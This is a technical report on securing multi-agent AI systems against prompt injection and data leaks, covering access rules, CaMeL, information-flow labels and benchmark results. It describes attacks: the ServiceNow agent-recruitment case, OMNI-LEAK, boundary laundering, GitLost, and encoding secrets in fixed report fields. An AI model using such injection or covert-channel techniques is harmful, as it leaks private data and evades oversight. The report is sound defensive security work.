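The shared-rights rule stops the leak. The records agent can't post, so the publishing agent can't post while working for the records agent, even if both models follow the attacker's instructions exactly. Unfortunately, the rule also stops the publishing agent from posting the totals.

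| Rights the publishing agent uses | Do customer details get out? | Do the totals reach the site? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | Yes | Yes |
| The manager's | Yes | Only when the manager starts the job |
| Those it shares with the records agent | No | No |

Under the shared-rights rule, an agent gains no extra rights by calling a more powerful one. This stops the attack, but it also removes much of the reason for having specialised agents. The company can resume posting totals by giving the records agent one extra right, to have them posted through a function that accepts only numbers. Both agents then share that right, and neither can use it to post free text.

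The rule also depends on identifying the caller correctly. If the publishing agent starts on its owner's schedule and finds the records agent's file in the inbox, the caller is formally its owner. The owner is allowed to post, so the rule lets the agent publish the details. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat everyone whose text has reached the agent as a caller, which requires a record of where each file came from.

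Longer chains create another gap. Suppose the records agent asks an office assistant agent to call the publishing agent, and the assistant has permission to post. If the system compares only the last two agents, it will find that both may post. The rights therefore have to narrow at every step and stay narrow:

```
rights for this step = rights passed on by the previous step ∩ this agent's own rights
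```

The symbol ∩ means "only what both have". The records agent starts the chain without the right to post, so no later agent can add that right.

### How one ServiceNow agent recruited another

The user's-rights rule can fail in ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle support tickets. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and share a task even if nobody designed a workflow to connect them. The security company AppOmni warned in November 2025 that attackers could exploit this, according to *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (The Hacker News, 2025).

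Aaron Costello, then head of research at AppOmni, created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it. An administrator then used an agent that reads and categorises tickets. This agent couldn't edit records, so the platform found another that could. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the low-privileged user's ticket, where the user could read them.

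This attack did not require data to leave ServiceNow, so an egress filter would not have stopped it. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email record contents to an outside address. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout.

Both agents had the administrator's rights because the administrator had started the conversation. The attack would have failed under the shared-rights rule because the first agent could only read and summarise tickets, so the second could not have edited a ticket on its behalf.

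The arrangement depended on three defaults. The standard models supported discovery, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and each published agent was discoverable by the others. ServiceNow told Costello that it intended this behaviour, and it updated its documentation. Costello agrees that the cause is configuration, calling it "expected behavior" rather than a bug in the AI. But he found that most users and even administrators were unaware of the components that connect agents, and customers can hardly be expected to separate agents that they don't know are connected.

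AppOmni had a commercial interest in the finding, since it launched a product to monitor Now Assist agents that same month (AppOmni, 2025). ServiceNow's confirmation makes the finding more credible, but Costello's demonstrations do not show how often such an attack would work.

His main remedies are to divide a company's agents into teams that each contain only what one task needs, and to require a person to approve any tool that edits records or sends email. Neither requires the product. Separate teams have much the same effect as separate folders, because an agent can't find agents on other teams and so can't recruit them.

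### Narrow, short-lived tokens

Software usually enforces these rules with *access tokens*, pieces of data that a program presents to a service to show what the program is allowed to do. An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it. NIST warns that many agents carry tokens or keys that last a long time and permit far more than the task requires.

A token for posting the totals could be much narrower:

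| Limit | Value for this job | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Create one post in the statistics section | Changing or deleting other pages |
| Service | The company's own site | Using the token anywhere else |
| Holder | The publishing agent's private key | Use by someone who has copied the token |
| Lifetime | Ten minutes | Use after the job is over |
| Chain | Records agent, then publishing agent | Regaining rights by going through a third agent |

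Existing standards cover much of this. OAuth 2.0, a widely used system for granting access, can issue tokens with a limited purpose and lifetime. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a private key, so a copied token is useless without that key. NIST also points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry permissions along a chain of people and agents and help narrow them at each step.

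The token should never be included in the job request or the report. NIST notes that credentials often lie unprotected in settings files, Markdown files and logs, and the hourly job would copy any such file. NVIDIA recommends a credential broker, a separate service that issues short-lived tokens on demand. The dispatcher could show the broker a valid request, and the broker could issue the token for the publishing agent alone.

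Short token lifetimes also help when the response to an incident goes wrong. If the token that Cline failed to cancel had lasted only ten minutes, it would have expired without anyone having to find it. Companies can also cancel a well-designed token without cutting off the user's own access, as Anthropic can with the one it gives each Cowork session.

Services should also check permissions at every request. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a support agent that keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up even after an attacker has taken over one of its components. The Directorate recommends that no agent be able to change its own privileges, and that any unapproved delegation have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

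Even a token this narrow permits one post, which is enough to publish the customer details if the post can contain free text.

### What the official guidance settles

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published their guidance (CISA, 2026). They want developers to give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys, and organisations to refuse any agent or key missing from a trusted registry. More broadly, they warn organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A company that followed this advice strictly would not let an agent read its customer records.

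NIST agrees that agents need their own identities, and wants each one tied to the person or system that operates it. Anthropic is less certain whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, and suggests the answer may be a blend. A separate identity shows which agent acted, but the company deploying the agent still has to choose whose access rights it uses.

NIST has yet to settle that choice. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how agents should act on someone's behalf, how to limit an agent's rights when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

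The advice on tokens is further along. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting them in September, and in October it added *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) to its series on agent identity. It has not yet published its planned practice guide, which will include worked examples built from commercial products. *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), lists the work as open for comments. The project will begin with agents inside a single enterprise and leave out those from untrusted outside sources, so a company whose publishing agent belongs to a contractor will have to work out more of the rules itself.

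## Handing over work without handing over instructions

The publishing agent has to read the records agent's report before it can post anything, and text in the report may change what the agent does, even if its access token grants few permissions. One defence is to split the publishing agent into one model that reads the report but can't act, and another that takes the actions without ever reading the report.

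### One model plans, another reads

Willison (2023) proposed this split for a single assistant in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A *privileged model* takes requests from the user and can use tools. A *quarantined model* reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores their results under names such as VAR1.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email:

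1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email.
2. The controller stores the email as VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model never reads the email or the summary, so an instruction hidden in either can't change which tools it uses. The quarantined model may well follow the instruction, but here the worst it can do is write a misleading summary.

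Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's answer only when that answer must be one of a fixed set of categories and the controller has checked it. Any longer answer could contain another injection. He calls his proposal "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use. One mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would also undo the protection.

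### CaMeL

The dual-model pattern protects the choice of actions but not their details. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the model may return the attacker's address instead, and the controller will carry out the planned action but send the document to the attacker.

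*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, deals with this. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. An *interpreter*, the software that runs the program, tracks which values came from which others and tags each value with its source and who may read it. The company can set a rule that email goes only to trusted addresses unless the user approves. Because Bob's address came from the notes, the interpreter would stop and ask the user for approval.

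Someone has to write these rules, and even Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admits that he has trouble with them.

Without them, data can still leak through an action already in the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model drafts a reply and the plan then sends it. An injected instruction leads the model to quote private notes in the draft, so the notes leak without the attacker adding an action. The publishing agent has the same weakness, since posting is its job.

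### Three protected agents and a leak

*Control-flow integrity* means that untrusted data cannot add new actions to an agent's plan. Under Peters-Gill and colleagues' more exact definition, the agent must follow a plan determined in advance by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan may have branches, and untrusted data may affect which branch the agent takes, but every branch must be there from the start. A CaMeL agent has this property.

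To find out whether a group of CaMeL agents has it too, the researchers built three agents, all running GPT-5.2 with no extra rules about data. An *orchestrator* received the user's request and gave work to the other two. A database agent could query a database, and a notification agent could send email and Slack messages. The user asked the orchestrator to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

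1. The orchestrator planned to get the records from the database agent, have them summarised, and ask the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The database agent returned the records, planted instruction included. Its planning model never read them.
3. The orchestrator's quarantined model wrote the summary, and the instruction survived. The orchestrator's planning model didn't read the summary either.
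4. The orchestrator put the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request, so its planning model read the whole sentence.
5. The notification agent's plan now included an email to the outside address as well as the message to Julie.

CaMeL worked as designed in all three agents, but the applicants' details still leaked through boundary laundering. This occurred at step 4, when the orchestrator took data that its own planning model was not allowed to read and passed it to another agent's planning model as an instruction.

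### Why separate protection isn't enough

Peters-Gill and colleagues then proved that the failure extends beyond these three agents. Their proof covers agents arranged in a tree, with the user's agent at the top. Each of the other agents has one parent, which calls it like a tool. Any such system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it has that property.

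The proof needs an *expressivity assumption*, which says that users can ask for reasonably varied work:

- For any tool an agent has, some instruction leads the agent to use it and return the result.
- For any two tools an agent has, some instruction leads the agent to use one and then use the other with input that depends on the first result. Either tool can be another agent, and both can be the same tool.

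The tree has more than one agent, so the agent with the untrusted tool must have a parent or a child.

If an agent has a child agent and a tool that returns untrusted data, some instruction can make it use the tool and then send the child a request that depends on the result. The child's plan then depends on untrusted data.

If an agent has a parent, some instruction leads the parent to call the agent, which uses a tool and returns the result. The parent then calls the same agent again with a request that depends on that result, so the agent now plans from untrusted data that it fetched during the first call.

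The result shows only that some instruction will break the system. A company whose agents do a few fixed jobs might never give such an instruction, and the assumption might not hold for that company. The proof also fails if no agent can put a tool's result into another agent's instructions, so blocking this may be a remedy.

Security researchers encountered a similar problem long before language models. *Noninterference* is the property that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examined whether such properties still hold when secure systems are connected. Noninterference can fail, though Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that it holds if there is no feedback between the systems. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) described a property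 called restrictiveness that does hold when systems are connected. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld) showed that two programs can each meet the condition that several practical security tools enforce and still be insecure together.

Removing feedback would not restore control-flow integrity, because when the agent with the untrusted tool has a child, the text only has to pass from parent to child.

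### What separate protection does stop

Running CaMeL on each agent still blocks attacks that need an agent to do something outside its own plan. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026) describes one such attack. The target system also has an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The database has a public table and a private one containing employees' social security numbers, and the database agent can open the private table only when working for a user with permission.

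The attacker has no such permission but can get text into the public table, perhaps by filing a complaint that the company stores there. Later, a user with permission asks a harmless question, and the database agent reads the attacker's text while looking up the answer. The agent then fetches the social security numbers and gets the orchestrator to have the notification agent email them to the attacker.

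When the attacker didn't know how the database was organised, GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers about once in every 7 to 9 questions, depending on the database's size, and GPT-4.1 leaked them once in every 34 to 56. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack on this system. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the route the attack took matters more now than how often it succeeded.

Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the attack with GPT-5.2 and CaMeL on each agent. It failed in all five trials, and the agents still answered ordinary questions correctly. Five trials are weak evidence, since an attack that works one time in five would fail all five about a third of the time. The design is better evidence because the database agent makes its plan before it reads the public table, so text in that table can't add a query to the private one.

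Running CaMeL on the records agent would similarly stop the research agent's notes from making the records agent open records that its task didn't require, but text from the notes could still end up in its report.

### Summaries that hide their source

Naik and colleagues also tested a mix of models, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini for the agents under it. The attack now succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the attacker's instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the orchestrator did not detect it. With the two models swapped, the attack succeeded no more than once in 84 questions.

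In this test, the model that first read the untrusted text mattered more than the model directing the work. That weighs against putting the best model in charge and using cheaper ones to read files.

Subagents can also make a system safer. Anthropic points out that they can isolate untrusted content by returning structured facts to the main agent instead of raw text. But the main agent may trust a summary more than its source, because the summary is tidy and comes from inside the company. A summary deserves no more trust than the least reliable text that went into it, whether it is the research agent's notes or the records agent's reports.

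### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, *multi-CaMeL*, divides each call from one agent to another into two parts. For the summary to Julie, a call would look roughly like this:

```
notification_agent(
    message   = "Send the summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables = { "summary": summary }
)
```

The notification agent's planning model reads only the message. It can write a plan to fetch and send the summary without reading the summary's contents, so an instruction hidden there is only passed along as text in a Slack message.

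The orchestrator's model might forget to separate the two parts, so the interpreter enforces the separation with two rules:

- The message must not depend on the output of any tool.
- Variables keep their tags when they pass to another agent.

The rule about messages is enough to restore control-flow integrity. The user's instruction determines the orchestrator's plan, including every message it might send. Each message determines the plan of the agent that receives it, and so on down the tree. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of a plan an agent takes, which is called *branch steering*. If the plan is to alert a manager whenever a report mentions a complaint, an attacker can cause an alert by putting a false complaint in a report.

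The rule about tags lets a company apply the same data rules to every agent, such as one that allows applicants' details to go only to staff. These data rules could stop a leak through a planned action. The researchers switched the data rules off for their tests, so their results cover only added actions.

The interpreter can also miss some of the ways untrusted data affects a value. Suppose a plan sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" if a web page contains a certain word. If the word is missing, "urgent" stays "no" and keeps its trusted tag, even though the page's author controlled the outcome. Multi-CaMeL inherits this gap from CaMeL, and the argument for control-flow integrity relies on the gap being closed.

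### Test results and costs

To test multi-CaMeL, the researchers adapted AgentDojo, a collection of office, banking, Slack and travel tasks with planted instructions. Their version, *MultiAgentDojo*, divides the tools among specialised agents under an orchestrator. The office tools, for example, go to separate email, calendar and file agents. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model in each setting:

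| Model | Attacks that succeeded with no CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5's score of zero without protection doesn't show that it is immune, because the benchmark may lack attacks that work on it. The researchers cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's low score probably reflects its limited ability. It completed only 28 percent of the tasks when nobody was attacking, so it may often have been unable to carry out the attacker's instructions.

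The 0.2 percent average for separate protection amounts to nine successful attacks in 4,745 attempts, and all nine were boundary laundering. In one, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites, which contained an instruction to send someone else a malicious link. The orchestrator copied a page's text into its request to the Slack agent, which then sent the link.

Nine attacks may be enough to justify a second mechanism, because most of the benchmark's tasks probably don't create the conditions for boundary laundering. It can occur only when one agent puts what it has read into another agent's instructions. This happens every time a publishing agent takes its instructions from reports, so the benchmark's average is a poor guide to that agent's risk.

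The researchers measured the cost on AssetOpsBench, a set of maintenance tasks for industrial equipment. They removed 29 tasks that nobody could complete as written, which left 112:

| Fall in completed tasks | All five models | GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on each agent | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
| Further fall with multi-CaMeL | 3.2 points | 0.85 points |
| Total | 24.8 points | about 14.3 points |

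CaMeL itself causes most of the drop in completed tasks, so a company that already uses it would lose few more by adding the second channel. A company adopting both might lose one task in seven, even with a strong model.

Most failures occurred because the agents had to plan before they saw any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result shows it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can't. In several cases a subagent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the parent's plan continued despite the mismatch. Developers also have to document the format of every tool's output, since the planning model must write a program to handle output it will never read.

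### Agents that meet only through files

The three-agent company doesn't meet the proof's assumptions. Its agents leave files in shared places and never call one another, no single user is at the top, and a file could eventually return to the agent that wrote it. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave such systems for later work.

The same failure can happen through files. It only requires untrusted text from one agent, such as a report in the inbox, to arrive where another agent's planning model will read it as a request. Putting CaMeL on each of the company's agents therefore wouldn't be enough.

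The remedy is harder to apply here because the hourly job loses the record of where a file's contents came from when it copies the file, whereas the interpreter in multi-CaMeL tracks the source of each call's contents. The company can still separate instructions from data by having the publishing agent's planning model take its task only from its owner and treat each report as a variable that it can't read. If the model treats every report this way, the company doesn't need to identify which ones contain text from the web.

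Text in a report could then no longer cause the publishing agent to delete a page or send an email. To keep customer details out of the planned posts as well, the company needs either tags that stay with the data when it is copied or a report format that cannot include those details.

An agent can also come to treat untrusted text as trusted by saving it to a file and reading it again. *DualView* (Kim, Choi et al., 2026) calls this *stored injection*. In a dual-model agent, the planning model may handle a web page safely as a symbol that stands in for text it can't read. But when the agent saves its notes, the file has to contain the real text, because people and other programs need it. If the agent opens the file the next day, the planning model reads that text as ordinary file contents.

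DualView keeps two versions of a file that contains untrusted text. People and ordinary programs see the original, while the agent sees symbols in place of the untrusted parts, even after it writes those parts to a file and reads them back. The software routes each tool call to the right version and keeps the two consistent. It runs as a plug-in for the OpenClaw agent and requires no changes to the agent's tools. In the researchers' tests, it blocked every injection, including stored ones, and the agent remained almost as useful as it was without DualView.

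DualView would suit the research agent, which rereads its own notes. The hourly job is harder to cover because, if it runs outside DualView, it will presumably copy the original version, and the publishing agent will receive the full text. The publishing side would then have to mark the whole file as untrusted when it arrives.

Some products now separate only the parts of a message that have caused trouble. According to The Hacker News' *New attacks trick OpenClaw AI agent* (2026), OpenClaw used to mix contact names and location labels into the model's prompt, and a fix moved them to a separate channel for untrusted details. The security company Imperva, which reported the flaw, found the same pattern in other assistants. A separate channel gives firm protection only if the planning model never reads it. Otherwise the defence still depends on the model ignoring any instructions it finds there.

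### Reports with fixed fields

A *schema* is a fixed list of the fields that a file may contain and the values that each may take. The company could require every report to look like this:

```
date:       a date
region:     one of eight names
customers:  a whole number from 0 to 65,535
```

The hourly job would reject any file with an extra field or a value that isn't allowed. A number can't hold an instruction or a customer's name and address. An ordinary script could then put the figures into a prepared sentence and post it, so the company might not need a publishing agent for this task.

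The same idea works when an agent has to judge something it reads. Willison describes a pattern called *map-reduce*, in which a separate subagent reads each file and answers only yes or no. In his example, an assistant has to send this month's invoices to the accounts department, and the subagents decide which files are relevant. A malicious file can cause its subagent to wrongly answer yes, so that the file is sent to accounts, but it can't affect how the assistant treats the other files.

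*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) enforces such limits with a programming language. Its agents act by writing programs in Haskell, where a program's *type* specifies what it returns and what it may do while running. If the developer asks for a whole number, the system rejects any program that returns text or tries to open a file. A subagent can never have more permissions than its parent.

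Unlike a CaMeL agent, one of these agents can look at a result and then decide what to do next, and Zhou and colleagues report that it completes more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL. But a parent may put text it has read into a subagent's instructions. The subagent could then follow an attacker's request, if the subagent's type permits it.

### How much a fixed field can leak

A schema keeps out sentences, but an attacker who controls the records agent can still encode secrets in the allowed values. The eight region names, for example, could stand for 000, 001, 010 and so on, so the region field can carry three bits. A field with *N* possible values can carry log₂ *N* bits.

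A typical encryption key has 256 bits. Dividing 256 by 3 gives 85.3, so 86 reports are enough to send the whole key. At one report an hour, that takes less than four days. Fields with more values are faster:

| What the sender can choose in each report | Bits per report | Reports needed for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| One of eight regions | 3 | 86 |
| A whole number from 0 to 65,535 | 16 | 16 |
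| Both | 19 | 14 |
| Fifty letters in any order | 235 | 2 |

The attacker only has to read the public posts and know the code. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, so 12 reports could carry one in the region field alone.

Sending fewer reports helps protect secrets that are replaced often. With one report a day and only the region field, leaking the 256-bit key would take 86 days. If the company replaced its keys every 30 days, the attacker would get at most 90 bits of each key, leaving far too many to guess. Customers don't change their phone numbers every month, so a slow leak could still expose their details.

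It is better to have an ordinary database query produce the totals, so that the records agent can't encode anything in them. If the agent has to produce them, a script could recalculate the totals and reject reports that don't match. Filenames and delivery times can also carry data, so the hourly job should set both.

*Twin Agent* (2026) offers a compromise for work that doesn't fit a schema. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted material and passes short hints to a Safe Agent, which does the work. A budget limits how much information the hints can contain. In three sets of tests, attack success fell substantially while the agents kept much of their usefulness, and a smaller budget made them more secure but less useful. The design has no formal guarantee. A budget is also better at limiting leaks of secrets than at blocking instructions, because a harmful instruction can be as short as "post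 the whole file".

### GitHub's split between proposing and applying

GitHub has built a handoff of this kind into a product. Its Agentic Workflows run agents on GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated jobs. By default, everything in such a job has the same level of trust, so a hijacked agent could use any password or tool that the job can reach, as GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains. GitHub therefore divides the work among several jobs:

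1. The agent runs with permission to read but not to write, and without any secrets. It writes the changes it wants to a file.
2. A detection job examines the file for leaked secrets, malicious code and signs of prompt injection.
3. Separate jobs with permission to write clean up the proposals and apply the ones that the workflow allows.

The agent can only request operations that the workflow's owner has listed, such as adding a comment or a label, and the owner can limit how many of each it can request. GitHub concludes that even a fully compromised agent can't change the code directly. Cline's release job would run whatever the sorting agent left in the cache the two shared, whereas GitHub's final jobs treat the agent's file as a list of requests.

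The protection depends on what the owner allows. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that some configurations publish content or merge code without human review. If a workflow merges the agent's code automatically, a later job may run it.

Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, an attack that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. It worked despite the split between the agent and the job that posts its comments. A stranger's public problem report steered an agent that could read the company's private repositories as well as its public ones. The agent could also propose public comments, so it could put private material in one. It didn't need write permission because the other job posted the comment.

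A comment is free text, so limiting the agent to comments doesn't limit what it can reveal. GitHub's detection job looks for secrets such as passwords, but a private design document may contain nothing that looks like one. An agent that answers strangers should have access only to public repositories, so that it has no private information to reveal.

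## Labels that stay with data when files are copied

A fixed format works for customer totals because they are only numbers. It helps less with free text, since a schema can't distinguish a harmless paragraph from one that contains a customer's address. The company could instead label every file with who may read the contents and whether they came from a trusted source, then check the label before anything leaves. *Information-flow control* means tracking such labels as data moves and blocking any movement that would violate them. It works only if the label stays with the contents, and ordinary copying often drops the label.

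### How labels combine

Much of the theory comes from Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Denning observed that ordinary permissions control who can open a file but not where its contents can go next. In her model, every piece of information belongs to a class, and the classes have a fixed ordering. Information may move only to a class that is equally or more restricted.

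Systems for agents usually attach two labels to data. The *confidentiality label* lists who may read the data, and the *integrity label* records whether its source is trusted. When an agent combines data from several sources, the result gets the *join* of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that keeps every source's restrictions.

For reader lists, the join contains only the readers that appear on every list. Suppose support and billing staff may read the customer records, while billing staff and directors may read the sales forecast. A report that draws on both may go only to billing:

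```
{support, billing} ⊔ {billing, directors} = {billing}
```

The symbol ⊔ stands for the join. For integrity, a single untrusted source makes the result untrusted. A report based on customer records and notes from the web is therefore untrusted, and only support and billing may read it.

Denning showed that if every operation respects the ordering, any sequence of operations does too. The company can therefore check each handoff in a chain of agents separately without missing a route that only appears when the handoffs are combined. But the labels have to be right at every step, so a single job that drops them removes the guarantee for everything after it.

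Data can also influence a result without being copied into it, as in the earlier example of a web page that determined whether a plan's "urgent" value changed. Denning called this an *implicit flow*. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can leak data in the same way. In one test, an attacker asked an agent to clean up a page that mixed real private records with invented ones. The agent refused to delete the real records, so the attacker could tell which ones they were.

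### When data may leave

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that tracks both labels while an agent works. Before the agent sends anything, FIDES can apply two rules:

- **Reader rule:** everyone who will receive the data is on its reader list.
- **Trust rule:** no untrusted data influenced the decision to send it.

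A company can require both rules or accept either one. Requiring both is safer but blocks a lot of ordinary work. If an employee asks an agent to send a contract to a new client who isn't on the contract's reader list, the reader rule blocks the request. The trust rule would allow it, because the request came from the employee and no outsider's text was involved.

*Declassification* is a deliberate, authorised relaxation of a confidentiality label. Researchers call it *robust declassification* when a system allows it only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision, because an attacker then can't cause it by planting text. Costa and colleagues reason that such a release can be assumed intentional.

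That assumption is risky for the three-agent company. If the records agent has read nothing untrusted and decides on its own to send a customer's file out for an address check, the trust rule allows it. The rule also allows a working copy containing names to be sent out by mistake. In Anthropic's exercise with the pasted prompt, the request came from the agent's own user, so it would have counted as trusted. The rule would then have allowed the credentials to be sent out if the file holding them was also labeled trusted.

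Requiring only one of the two rules therefore protects against planted text but does little to prevent shortcuts and mistakes. For customer records, the company should require the reader rule every time and have someone change the reader list when there is a good reason.

### Why a model's output inherits every label

Nobody can yet tell reliably which words in a model's input influenced which part of its answer, so FIDES gives each answer the join of the labels on everything in the input. If the records agent reads fifty customer files and one web note, whatever it writes next counts as both private and untrusted, even if it is unrelated to any of them. A less restrictive label would be a guess, since a model can paraphrase or translate private text until none of the original wording remains.

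Costa and colleagues mention a less strict method that finds which messages influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those messages alone. They left it out of FIDES for simplicity.

One web page can make a whole conversation untrusted. Like the dual-model pattern, FIDES can keep text out of the conversation by storing it in variables, but it does so only if reading the text would make the conversation's label more restrictive. When a model reads the hidden text and answers a question about it, FIDES also labels the answer with its type, so a company can accept a yes or no derived from an untrusted email but refuse a sentence.

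Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed with no attack, averaged over four kinds of work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 152 | 84% |
| FIDES, rules switched off | 21 | 61% |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 0 | 50% |

Enforcing the rules stopped every attack, even for the ordinary agent. Hiding text in variables made it possible to complete some of the tasks that the rules had prevented. With o1, a stronger model, the gap between FIDES and the ordinary agent under the same rules grew from 8 points to 16. Many of the remaining failures were intended. For instance, several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid when the file is untrusted.

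FIDES tracks explicit flows, so it could miss something like the refusal to delete real records. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because the agent could use almost no tools with publicly visible effects after reading anything private.

### A command line that tracks labels

FIDES works with tools whose effects are easy to predict, such as one that sends an email. A command line is harder to control, because one short command can open hundreds of files and start other programs. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, describe a command line that observes what each command does instead of trying to predict it:

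1. The command starts with the label of the agent's *context*, which covers everything the agent has read in the session.
2. The command runs in a sandbox. A monitor in the core of the operating system records every file that the command or any program it starts opens, and FLOWSH joins those files' labels to the command's label.
3. All network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox. Before forwarding a request, the proxy checks the command's label against the destination. It checks requests that only read as well.
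4. Changes to files go into a temporary layer. The command can see its own changes, but programs outside the sandbox can't.
5. When the command ends, FLOWSH checks the changes. It applies them if the rules allow, and otherwise asks a person to approve or reject them all together.
6. FLOWSH puts the command's final label on every file the command created or changed, and on the text it returns to the agent.

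The label of a command *c* is:

```
label(c) = label of the agent's context
         ⊔ labels of any variables the agent passed to c
         ⊔ labels of all files that c opened
         ⊔ labels of all servers that c connected to
```

When a command changes an existing file, FLOWSH joins this label with the one the file already has.

FLOWSH treats files and network requests differently because it can discard a file change but can't take back a request. Pillar's researchers found that, in several coding agents, a program outside the sandbox ran a file moments after the agent wrote it. FLOWSH's temporary layer prevents this by hiding the file from the outside program until FLOWSH has checked it.

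If the monitor can't keep up with a command that opens many files, FLOWSH pauses the command. If the monitor still misses a record, FLOWSH gives the command the most restrictive label possible, as though the command had read everything.

FLOWSH stores labels in *extended attributes*, small pieces of data that Linux keeps with a file but outside its contents. The label belongs to the file rather than its name, so the agent can't remove it by renaming the file or reaching it through a link. A separate label covers the filenames in each folder, because filenames can carry private data too. Commands can't forge labels because FLOWSH discards any they write.

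Two other systems also combine monitoring with fixed rules. *Tether* (2026) holds a command's file changes in a temporary layer and uses a monitor written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to decide whether to keep them. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces its rules inside the operating system's kernel and lets agents add their own rules without weakening those set above them. Kim and colleagues point out that neither paper describes how file labels survive a restart of the monitor. This matters when the monitor restarts after one agent writes a file and before another reads it.

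### One customer record, step by step

Suppose the company runs all three agents and the hourly job through FLOWSH on one computer. It labels the customer records as trusted and readable by support and billing, and labels all web pages as untrusted and readable by anyone. The leak then goes as follows:

| Step | Label afterwards |
|---|---|
| The research agent saves a web page in its notes | Notes: untrusted, anyone |
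| The records agent reads the notes | Agent's context: untrusted, anyone |
| The records agent opens a customer record and writes a report | Report: untrusted, support and billing |
| The hourly job copies the report to the inbox | Copy: untrusted, support and billing |
| The publishing agent opens the copy | Agent's context: untrusted, support and billing |
| The publishing agent tries to post | Refused |

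The post fails the reader rule because the public is not on the reader list, and it fails the trust rule because text from the web influenced the agent. The details don't reach the site even if the models follow the attacker's instructions exactly.

The copy has the right label even though the copying program doesn't handle labels. The job had to open the report to copy it, so the report's label became part of the job's label. FLOWSH then put the job's label on everything the job wrote. A compressed or encrypted copy would get the label too, whereas a proxy that searches posts for customer details could miss them in either form.

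The company can also stop the file earlier, because FLOWSH lets an administrator set the most restrictive label each folder will accept. If the inbox accepts only data that anyone may read, FLOWSH holds the copy back, so the details never reach the publishing agent.

The totals don't get through either. The records agent computes them from customer records, so they have the same reader list as those records. A label shows where data came from, but it can't show whether adding up data from ten thousand customers has removed everything private about them.

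### Declassifying the totals

Someone has to authorise the release of the totals. The simplest way to do this is with a small program outside the monitor that runs one fixed database query and labels the result as readable by anyone. The company has to review this program carefully, because it is the one place where private data can become public. The program shouldn't let the agent choose the query, because the agent could then ask how many customers live at a particular address and learn about a single person.

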